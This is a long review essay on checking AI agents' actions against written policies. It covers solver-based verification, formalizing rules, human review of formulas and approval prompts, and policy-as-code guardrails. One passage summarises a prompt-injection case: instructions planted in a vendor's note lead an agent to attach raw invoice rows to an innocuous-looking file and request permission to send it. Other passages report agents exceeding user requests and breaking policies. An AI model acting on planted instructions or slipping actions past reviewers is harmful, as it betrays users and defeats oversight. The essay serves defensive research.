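Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first turn the policy into typed variables and rules, which the company can correct and reuse. After each chatbot answer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver gives each translation a confidence score, which is the share of the three that imply "if P then C" without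 making P contradictory. By default, the service continues only if the score is three out of three. The solver then checks whether the policy and the premises together imply the conclusion, and if they do, the service approves the answer as valid.

In one of their examples, a park charges $50 for admission, or three-quarters of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but only 25% off if they pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of admission. Any discount carries a $10 fee, and a 10% tax applies to the total. A 70-year-old with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. Without credits she would need (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, but she can afford to visit if she uses $15 of credits. Admission and the fee then come to $38.125, for which she pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, or $35.34 with tax. The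 solver finds this case, so the service withholds approval. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver's arithmetic doesn't depend on a model's reasoning once the translation is right.

The researchers tested the service on 563 answers to questions about documents, of which 377 were valid. They made most of the invalid ones by altering correct answers mechanically, such as by deleting a condition or reversing the claim. They tested each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy rules that no person had corrected. The table also gives results for a single translation and for three language models that judged the answers directly and had to be unanimous.

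| | Three translations agree | One translation | Three model judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct approvals | 169 | 317 | 366 |
| wrong approvals | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| valid answers not approved | 962 | 814 | 765 |
| "soundness" | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.8% | 7.6% |

The service's claimed soundness of over 99% rests on an unusual definition. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which here is 1 − 10/1,689. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. They acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention and also report recall, the share of valid answers that the service approves, which was 14.9%.

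They chose the measure because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. For the accounts agent, the share of approved payments that are wrong matters more, and here 5.6% of approved answers were wrong. Soundness in this sense also depends on the mix of answers. The service approved 1.8% of the answers that weren't valid, so if every answer it received were wrong, its soundness would be 98.2%.

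Requiring the three translations to agree removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong approvals but also nearly half of the correct ones, so the remaining approvals were only slightly more reliable. Some errors may come from the policy rules, and agreement among the translations cannot correct those errors.

When the service doesn't approve an answer, it returns the cases that make the answer true or false, and a language model can use them to revise it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself decided which revised answers to approve, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS and were testing their company's product, on data they haven't published. They note that mechanical alterations may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

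### When every translation has the same mistake

Suppose each of three translators gets 5% of sentences wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.05³ of sentences, or one in 8,000. Now suppose all translators make the same mistake on 4% of sentences, and each makes other errors on another 1%. Each is still wrong 5% of the time, but all three agree on a mistake for at least one sentence in 25. A fourth translator wouldn't catch these shared mistakes, because it would make them too.

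The Harlow contract could contain such a sentence. If it limits each invoice to 5,000 pounds without mentioning tax, three models might all use *net*, because prices between businesses usually exclude tax. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to interpret such sentences the same way.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, measured how much voting can help. They had a small language model write ten formulas for each of a set of logic problems, then used a solver to group equivalent formulas. A formula picked at random was correct for 24.1% of the problems, and a formula from the largest group was correct for 25.9%. For 68.5% of the problems, none of the ten formulas was correct, so no way of choosing among them could have worked. Better models will produce more correct formulas,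 but a vote will still only be able to choose among the formulas they write.

The same researchers measure disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of formulas in group i. Ten formulas in groups of four, three, two and one have an entropy of 1.85 bits, and ten equivalent formulas have an entropy of zero. Hou and colleagues use the largest group when entropy is low, have a model choose between the two largest when it is moderate, and merge the candidates or discard the problem when it is high. This is a sensible way to decide where to look for errors, but if all ten formulas limit *net* instead of *gross*, the entropy is also zero.

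### Translating the formula back

Another check, like VeriSafe Agent's, translates the formula back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model turns a sentence into a formula, describes that formula in English, and turns the description into a second formula. A solver then determines whether the two formulas are equivalent, so nobody has to supply a correct formula for comparison.

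Suppose the firm's instruction is "Pay an invoice if it is approved and the goods have arrived", and the first formula omits the second condition. The model accurately describes that formula as "Pay an invoice if it is approved", then accurately translates the description into a second formula. The two formulas match, so the check passes even though both are wrong.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both formulas can omit the same condition. The second formula is derived from the first, not directly from the original sentence, so a check with no mistakes in the last two steps would pass even if the first step was wrong. Improving the last two steps therefore makes the check less useful for finding errors in the original translation. The check can still be informative while models are imperfect, because a sentence that is hard to formalize may also produce a formula that is hard to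 describe.

The evidence is consistent with a weak signal of this kind. The researchers used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, a model identified the step that had lost the meaning and redid it, up to three times. After these repairs, 79% to 86% passed. When Claude diagnosed GPT's failures, GPT's pass rate rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

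A separate, much smaller language model compared each original rule with its English description to estimate whether the rules that passed the check were faithful. It labelled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed, but it also did so for about 16% of the rules that passed. These figures are rough because such models can confuse shared wording with shared meaning.

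One of the researchers also read 25 formulas without knowing which had passed the check, and found a minor flaw in 1 of the 14 that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed. If the check were useless, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur in about a fifth of such samples. The other eight failing formulas were faithful, so a failure may only mean that a later step went wrong.

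### Training a model to judge formulas

A wrong formula can also give the right answer in the case at hand, as the limit on *net* did for Harlow's invoice. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that a check based only on the solver's yes or no can't do better than chance at telling such a formula from a correct one.

Their alternative is a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. For training, they used a solver to compare thousands of candidate formulas with known correct ones. The model then learned to answer yes or no given only a problem and a candidate, without the correct formula. Its probability of answering yes is the candidate's score.

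Each method is judged by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct formula above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 950 formulas, the reward model scored 0.961 and a vote among five translations scored 0.863. In a separate test, the reward model scored 0.950 and a round-trip check scored only 0.578. The round-trip result is about what one would expect if accurate back-translation hides errors in the first formula.

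The result was much worse, 0.642, on one set of logic problems written in an unfamiliar style. The model also learned to predict the reference formula, which may not be what the sentence's writer meant. Singh and colleagues had a panel of language models vote on the intended meaning in a set of disputed translations. Their reward model matched the panel less well than an ordinary language model did, at 0.679 against 0.778. A panel of models is a poor substitute for the people who wrote the sentences, but the result is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of faithful translation. To train such a model, the accounts firm would also need many correct formulas for its own kind of instructions.

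### Ordering formulas by strength

A formula can be safe to enforce without matching the sentence exactly. If the contract limits invoices to 5,000 pounds including tax, the rule *gross* ≤ 4,000 blocks some legitimate payments but never allows a forbidden one. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, call such a formula sufficient. They call a formula necessary if it follows from the sentence, as *gross* ≤ 6,000 does here. A verifier needs a sufficient formula, but a supplier's customer who relies on a rule without enforcing it needs a necessary one.

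Their method begins with a language model that writes about ten candidate formulas. A solver determines which candidates imply which others and arranges them in an entailment graph, with arrows from stronger formulas, which allow less, to weaker ones. Suppose u is stronger than v, and u is already known to be sufficient. Moving to v adds only the cases that v allows and u doesn't, written v ∧ ¬u. Let s be a faithful formula for the sentence, let ctx be the background facts, and let ⊨ mean "implies in every possible case". Then, if u ∧ ctx ⊨ s,

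v ∧ ctx ⊨ s exactly when (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ ctx ⊨ s.

Nobody has s, so a language model, which the paper calls the entailment oracle, answers the question on the right by reading the original sentence and its context. If u is *gross* ≤ 5,000 and v is *net* ≤ 5,000, the added cases are invoices of at most 5,000 pounds before tax and more than 5,000 after it. The oracle has to decide whether the contract allows, for example, an invoice for 4,500 pounds plus 900 in tax, rather than whether a formula captures the contract. If its answer is no or uncertain, the search keeps the limit on *gross*.

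The search starts with the strongest candidates and moves to weaker ones as long as the oracle agrees, ending with the weakest candidates it can show to be sufficient. A second search starts with the weakest candidates and moves to stronger ones, checking each time whether the sentence guarantees what the stronger formula adds. It ends with the strongest necessary formulas.

### "Must be authenticated" in two settings

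Acar and Goldweber illustrate the searches with the policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four meanings:

| Candidate | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| certificate and token | certificates exchanged by both sides, and a signed token authorising payments |
| certificate and address | certificates exchanged by both sides, and an approved network address |
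| certificate | certificates exchanged by both sides |
| credential | any valid password-like key, token or certificate |

Each of the first two implies the third, which implies the fourth.

In one setting, the service handles card payments on an open network and must follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of authorisation. Some legitimate requests come from unlisted addresses, so the solver rules out "certificate and address". The downward search starts at "certificate and token". Dropping the token would admit requests without proof of authorisation, so the oracle rejects that change and the search stops. The upward search starts at "credential". The oracle agrees first that the policy guarantees the certificate, and then that it guarantees the token. Both searches end at "certificate and token", so no ambiguity remains.

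In the other setting, regulations require at least two independent layers of authentication. "Certificate and token" and "certificate and address" are both sufficient, and neither can lose its second layer. The upward search stops at "certificate", because the policy doesn't determine what the second layer must be. Let φ↓ be the sufficient formulas joined by "or", and φ↑ the necessary ones joined by "and". The ambiguity residue is

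φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ ctx,

which describes the cases that the candidates leave undecided. Here every request has a certificate, but at least one request lacks a token and at least one comes from an unlisted address. This leads to a specific question for whoever wrote the policy: must the second layer be a token or an address check, or would any independent layer do? An entropy of 1.85 bits wouldn't tell anyone what to ask. The researchers haven't yet tested whether such questions help.

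The example also shows how easily an oracle could go wrong. In the second setting, the oracle answers yes when asked whether the policy guarantees certificates. But a token and an address check, which the example counts as one layer each, would make two layers without any certificate, so a customer who relied on the certificates could be mistaken. This error doesn't affect the downward search, but a similarly plausible wrong yes there would let the verifier allow something the policy forbids.

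### What the graph achieved on cloud rules

The main theorem, which Acar and Goldweber checked in Lean, shows that if the oracle's "yes" answers are always correct, every formula the downward search returns is sufficient, however poor the candidates are. A wrong "no" only makes the search stop early, with a stricter rule than necessary. The theorem can't show that a particular language model's "yes" answers are always correct.

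The researchers tried the method on 64 safety rules for AWS resources, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the candidates and acting as the oracle. For 44 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, the researchers deployed configurations on AWS to find out what each rule really allowed, and a human expert then judged the selections.

| Method of choosing | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
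|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| self-consistency (a model picks the candidate most consistent with the rest) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| majority vote (largest group) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| same oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One rule required logging for every method (an operation a program can call) in a web interface. Four of the ten formulas meant "any methods have logging", which is true when there are no methods. Three others required at least one method and logging for all of them. The group of four won the majority vote, but AWS treats an interface with no logging configured as a violation. The graph kept the stricter formula, and its residue was exactly the case with no methods.

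The best evidence for the graph is the last row of the table, which shows the results when the researchers left it out and asked the oracle whether each whole formula was sufficient. A perfect oracle would give the same results either way, so the improvement must come from asking questions that the model answers more reliably. Without the graph, the oracle accepted a formula for three of the rules while rejecting a stronger one that implied it. Still, 20 safe selections out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

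A larger test used 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules. Claude flagged 13 of the graph's selections as suspect, which the researchers inspected by hand. Three were unsafe because the oracle had wrongly returned yes. The total number of unsafe selections could be higher, since nobody inspected the other 139 and Claude could misread statements in the same way as the oracle.

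In the remaining ten cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. The search in the theorem tests even its starting formulas, so it would return nothing. The researchers' program skips this test, assuming that the strongest candidates are sufficient, so it returned formulas that were too weak. The researchers found these cases by hand and counted them as abstentions, which gives at least 149 safe results out of 152. Counting the formulas the program returned, at least 13 of the 152 selections (8.6%) were unsafe.

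The skipped test also matters for the 44 rules on which all the candidates agreed. A single group of equivalent formulas has no arrows to test, so the program returns it without querying the oracle. If every candidate contained the same mistake, the graph as implemented would not catch it. The reported accuracy doesn't cover those 44 rules.

A logged example in the paper seems to contain such a mistake. The rule requires certain virtual servers to be "Nitro-based", meaning built on a particular AWS hardware design. According to the oracle's description, the stronger candidate only requires the configuration to name some server type, so an older type would satisfy it. The oracle correctly rejected the weaker candidate, but it evaluated only the difference between the two. Unless the background information excludes older servers, the stronger candidate, which the search kept, was already too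 weak.

The researchers also used a solver, with the expert's formulas for the 20 rules, to recheck the oracle's 30 "yes" answers. The solver confirmed 22, found one wrong and couldn't decide seven. The wrong answer didn't affect any of the selected formulas. As with Automated Reasoning checks, people at AWS evaluated their own method, but they tested real configurations, which gave a better standard of correctness than labels alone.

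### How far smaller questions answer the critics

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI say that nobody can write down when a text has been read correctly, and the entailment graph doesn't change that. Acar and Goldweber state that no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence. They do prove where an error must have occurred if the result is unsafe. If the search tests its starting formula and reaches its answer after k yes replies, each wrong with probability at most ε, the selected formula is unsafe with probability at most kε. This holds even if the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one reply is wrong can't exceed the sum of each reply's chance of being wrong. The firm would still have to estimate ε from tests on sentences like its own.

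This is better than a vote, in which a common misreading wins because it is common, but the search has to include the step that the AWS program leaves out. In "Pay Harlow's invoices up to 4,000 pounds", the limit could apply to the size of each invoice, the total paid, or each payment. The first two readings are the strongest candidates, and each implies the third. A program that accepts its strongest candidates as sufficient without checking could return the first and let the agent pay 5,500 pounds, even though the user meant to limit the total. A careful oracle would reject both because the instruction doesn't settle which one the user meant, and the search would return nothing unless some candidate combined the two limits.

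The questions may be the graph's most useful product for the firm. Most accounts managers could say whether the agent is allowed to pay an invoice for 4,500 pounds plus 900 in tax, though few could say whether a formula in logic captures the contract with Harlow.

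## Controlled language and human confirmation

People can settle what a rule means in two ways that don't rely on a language model's reading. They can write the rule in a restricted form of English that an ordinary program translates into logic. Or they can review a draft formula, or something derived from it, and approve or reject the formula.

### English with one reading per sentence

A controlled natural language looks like an ordinary language but limits its vocabulary, grammar or meanings. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, describes 100 based on English, the oldest from 1930. Some are meant only to help people understand each other or to make texts easier to translate. According to *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019), Attempto Controlled English was the first one that a program could translate into first-order logic,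 the standard logic of "every" and "some".

In ordinary English, "A director approves every invoice" doesn't settle whether the same director must approve them all. Attempto gives the wider scope to whichever of "a" and "every" comes first, so the sentence always becomes

∃d (director(d) ∧ ∀i (invoice(i) → approves(d, i))),

where ∃d means "there is a d such that". One director has to approve everything. If the firm wants to let Patel and Osei divide the invoices between them, it has to write "Every invoice is approved by a director", which puts ∀i in front.

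*How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis* (2009) points out that every Attempto text has a single formal meaning. Engineers can therefore test the translation program once instead of checking its output every day. But a manager who doesn't know the rule about word order may write the first sentence and mean the second. The program will translate it without a warning. If Patel then approves one invoice and Osei the other, the verifier will block both payments. Attempto also treats *approves* as a name without a definition, so the formula doesn't determine whether Harlow's billing stamp counts.

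NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) takes a similar approach to requirements about time. Its language, FRETISH, builds each sentence from fixed fields. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which uses the tool for a robot that helps people dress, lists seven fields. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. The firm could write, "In awaiting_approval the agent shall never satisfy payment_sent."

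| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| scope | In awaiting_approval |
| component | the agent |
| shall | shall |
| timing | never |
| response | satisfy payment_sent |

This means that no payment goes out at any moment when the invoice is awaiting approval. In LTL, that is

G(awaiting_approval → ¬payment_sent).

FRET keeps the original English next to the formal version. Requirements about time are easy to get subtly wrong, so it also explains each one in text and diagrams and has a simulator (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022). *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that an industrial partner working on an aircraft engine controller found FRETISH much clearer than the original requirements and said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning". This is one partner's opinion, without a count of the errors the tool prevented.

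Even when a sentence has one fixed reading, the writer may have meant something else. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), a FRETISH requirement that applies "after" a mode takes effect only after the last moment at which the mode holds. Suppose the firm wants a director to countersign payments to Harlow after a dispute, and disputes occur in March and September. Under FRET's reading, the requirement starts after the September dispute, so a payment in June needs no countersignature, although the manager probably wanted the requirement to start in March.

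A user in a hurry won't write in a controlled language such as FRETISH, so these languages suit rules that a firm drafts once. A language model could translate the user's instruction into FRETISH, but someone would then have to check that the translation matches what the user meant.

### Whether people can check a formula by reading it

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI see an advantage in people being able to inspect a formal specification. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), from IBM Research, relies heavily on this advantage. It proposes that engineers write and review a specification and prove properties of it, while a language model generates code that nobody has to read line by line. The proposal is sensible only if reviewers notice when the specification is wrong.

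Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people can interpret specifications written in temporal logic. They found 25 papers published from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The test used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time windows to LTL. For example, G[0,10](x < 3) means that x stays below 3 from time 0 to time 10. Each participant saw 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether some plan that obeyed it would lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

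Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score 50% on average. Participants recognised most of the valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. Participants who knew formal methods tended to do better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

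Neither replacing the symbols with English text nor drawing the formula as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. This is a problem for controlled languages too, because a FRETISH sentence has one formal reading, but a manager who knows ordinary English may read it differently.

The 45% is not an estimate of how well the firm's manager would do, because everyone was new to the task and imagining every route across a board is harder than reading three conditions on an invoice.

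In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) set a task closer to ordinary reading. They asked students on a logic course, and researchers who already knew LTL, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. They started the project after a roboticist gave a talk that introduced LTL with a mistake, and nobody in the audience noticed it despite having some knowledge of the logic.

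| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

People made fewer mistakes when reading than when writing, which supports having them review a machine's draft. The error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused mistakes in an earlier round. But these readers had training that an accounts manager lacks. About half of the 57 students misread the ordinary "until" as the weak one, which doesn't require the awaited event ever to happen. They might well approve a rule that the firm violates whenever a manager permanently rejects an invoice.

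More effort from the reader doesn't seem to be enough. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, had 55 adults judge specifications in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. Before answering, some had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. Those who drew routes scored 66%, or 67% if a program also checked their routes, while those who only read the specification scored 62%. The differences weren't significant, and drawing took about twice as long.

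The routes people drew may explain why it helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes, but hadn't found a losing one. Similarly, three correct payments don't show that the firm's rule would block a wrong one. One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught.

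### Cases that separate two formulas

Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could look for such cases and show them to the reviewer. If a language model has drafted more than one formula, a solver can find a case that one allows and another forbids.

Suppose the firm's rule is "Never pay an invoice before a manager has approved it", and the model drafts

¬paid W approved

and

G(paid → approved).

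Both look right. The W formula bars payment until the first moment of approval and restricts nothing after that. The G formula requires the approval to be in force whenever the agent pays. A solver looking for a difference might return this case:

| Day | approved | paid |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | no |
| Tuesday | no | yes |

The W formula allows the payment because an approval came on Monday. The G formula forbids it because no approval is in force on Tuesday. Instead of the formulas, the manager sees a question: "You approved this invoice on Monday and withdrew your approval on Tuesday. May the agent still pay it?" If she says no, the program discards the W formula. One answer is enough here because every sequence that obeys the G formula also obeys the W formula, so there is no opposite case to ask her about.

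With k yes-or-no answers, a user can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates, so ten candidates with different meanings need at least four questions, and as many as nine if each answer eliminates only one. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) uses the method for Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. Its program generates cases for the user to classify as desirable or not, and the answers leave at most one candidate.

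The best evidence that such cases help comes from PICK, a tool presented in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Users rate cases on which a language model's candidates differ. The tool works for LTL, access-control policies and regular expressions (patterns for matching text). In experiments, rating cases worked significantly better than showing users the candidates themselves. It also helped users notice when every candidate was wrong.

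They may often need that help. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) uses a collection of attempts, gathered over years, by users of a teaching website to formalize short requirements in Alloy. For "A professor cannot teach colleagues", the collection contains 312 wrong specifications that all differ in meaning. A model that drafts only a few candidates can easily miss the right one.

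Questions about cases where the candidate formulas differ also miss any mistake that all the candidates share. For example, both formulas for the firm's rule allow the agent to pay an approved invoice twice. A good tool would therefore also ask about some cases where the candidates agree, such as a double payment.

### Approving one action after another

The firm could leave the rule alone and have someone approve each payment. The reviewer then judges one concrete action, which should be easier than judging a formula, but the approval request may leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the agent put the individual invoice entries in a file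 called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
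|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better with the stated consequence than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The statements in the study were also always correct, whereas the program that would have to produce them detected only 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

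Suppose the firm's agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad. Even with the best display, at the rates in the last row, a reviewer would stop seven or eight of the bad requests, refuse about 140 of the 990 good ones, and spend more than nine hours on the task. In practice, the reviewer would probably refuse fewer of both kinds, because someone who sees one bad request in a hundred has less reason to stay alert than a volunteer who sees one in two.

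Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described this kind of approval fatigue. They became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to user approval that commercial agents offer is often a second language model that reviews the actions, and users may have little or no control over that model.

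Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts, but people are reluctant to use them in place of case-by-case decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group, which first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked only about 40%.

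People with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. The comparison is imperfect because people with rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask", and Yan added some of these people after random assignment had ended. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since all 31 people said yes when the agent asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But 17 of 23 people let it read private messages that it didn't need.

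If the manager at the accounts firm answers "no" about withdrawn approvals, the agent can apply that answer to every later invoice. If she answers "ask me each time", the agent will have to ask again whenever an approval is withdrawn, perhaps in the middle of a long list of other requests.

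## Turning policy documents into enforceable rules

A manager who answers "no" to a question about withdrawn approvals has in effect added a rule to the firm's payment policy. Businesses write many such rules in prose, for refunds, spending or medical records, and expect employees to follow them. An agent given the same rules in its instructions can still break them. Policy-as-code means writing such rules in a language that a program can enforce. For an agent, that program is a reference monitor, which intercepts each action and allows or blocks it under a fixed policy.

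In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) describe a system that compiles a policy document into guard code before the agent starts. The guard code is attached to tools, the operations an agent can call, such as cancelling a booking. It checks each action before the agent takes it. They demonstrated the system on airline customer service and call their results preliminary.

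### From a sentence to a blocked payment

Suppose the accounts firm's policy reads: "The agent may pay an approved invoice into the supplier's registered account. No payment may exceed 5,000 pounds." In Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, this becomes:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
  resource.approved &&
  context.account == resource.supplier.account
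};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.pence > 500000 };
```

The *principal* is whoever acts, here the agent, and the *resource* is the invoice. The *context* holds the details of this payment order, with the amount in pence because the comparison uses whole numbers. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The agent can't delete an invoice, because no rule permits that.

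To turn the document into this code, a language model or a person first separates the requirements from sentences that only give information. The model or person must then match each term in the requirements to a tool argument or an entry in the firm's records. For example, "the supplier's registered account" becomes a field in the supplier register. A schema declares these fields and their types, and Cedar's validator rejects any rule that uses a field missing from the schema.

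Once the rules are written, a solver can check them for two kinds of fault. A rule is vacuous if it never applies or always applies. For example, a ban on payments that are both above 5,000 pounds and below 1,000 would block nothing. Rules contradict each other if together they allow nothing, as when one permits only payments above 5,000 pounds and another forbids those payments. Neither check would detect a limit mistakenly written as 50,000 pounds instead of 5,000.

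The monitor's work at run time is then simple, because a tool call arrives with named arguments and needs no translation. Automated Reasoning checks, by contrast, have to translate each chatbot answer before they can test it.

### How often the rules exist at all

This procedure needs a policy with definite rules. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents and found that 85% gave the agent no concrete policy. Forty-nine gave no safety instructions, and another 19 gave only goals, such as maintaining discretion. Five gave concrete rules, all for agents with a narrow job. Two gave rules for single tasks, and five were unclear.

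Without a written rule, the people who label test cases can label them inconsistently. In one customer-relations benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse a question about whether recent discussions show that a sales lead is "qualified", because answering would breach privacy. But it is supposed to answer another question with almost the same wording, so no policy could satisfy both labels.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the rules companies write down. An airline that has run a call centre for decades probably has more rules than any research group would invent for a test. But the review suggests that much of the research on agent safety has measured compliance with rules that nobody stated.

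### What a program can and cannot enforce

Hong and colleagues then went through three policies requirement by requirement. Two came from benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. They had language models write the third, for an assistant that works with medical records. They judged that ordinary programmed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

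Checking a tool's arguments before the call goes through is enough for 61 of the 93. Most of the others need a fixed output format, a programmed request for the user's confirmation, or a fixed message in place of one the model writes. Only five require the program to track the order of events or the flow of information.

The other 26% are mostly about conversation and judgement:

- Some govern tone or persona. The medical assistant must remain neutral, for example.
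- Some forbid the agent to make things up.
- Some prescribe the order of a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Some need common sense. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

A developer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder but enforceable one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer uses the word "compensation". That rule would keep the tools blocked for a customer who writes "I want something back for the six hours I lost" and unblock them for one who writes "I'm not after compensation".

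They also coded the checks and measured what happened. In both conditions the agent had the full policy in its instructions.

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

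The checks reject exactly the calls that the researchers count as violations, so violations fell to zero in every row once the checks were in place. The car benchmark's own compliance measure, which relies partly on a language model as judge, is more informative. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

The higher completion rates are more surprising, because one might expect a restricted agent to complete fewer tasks. The increases were statistically significant for the car and the medical records but not for the airline. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped. An agent whose call fails with an explanation can try something else, whereas an unchecked agent may end the task with a wrong action.

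### An 88-rule medical policy in Cedar

Hong and colleagues coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules by hand. Of the other 11, one was already in the benchmark, and ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Having a language model write the rules should be quicker. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried this in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, using the same policy, whose full text has 88 rules.

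Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar code. Cedar's tools checked it for syntax errors, schema mismatches, contradictions and vacuous rules, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether it matched the prose. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 translate further restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools. They then replayed recorded runs and counted those in which the rules would have blocked something.

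The rules can block tool calls but not conversation, so the clearest figures come from runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record.

| Tasks | Tools in the recorded runs | Runs that attempted a write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | generic web requests | 89 | 100% |
| ordinary | one tool per operation | 84 | 94.0% |
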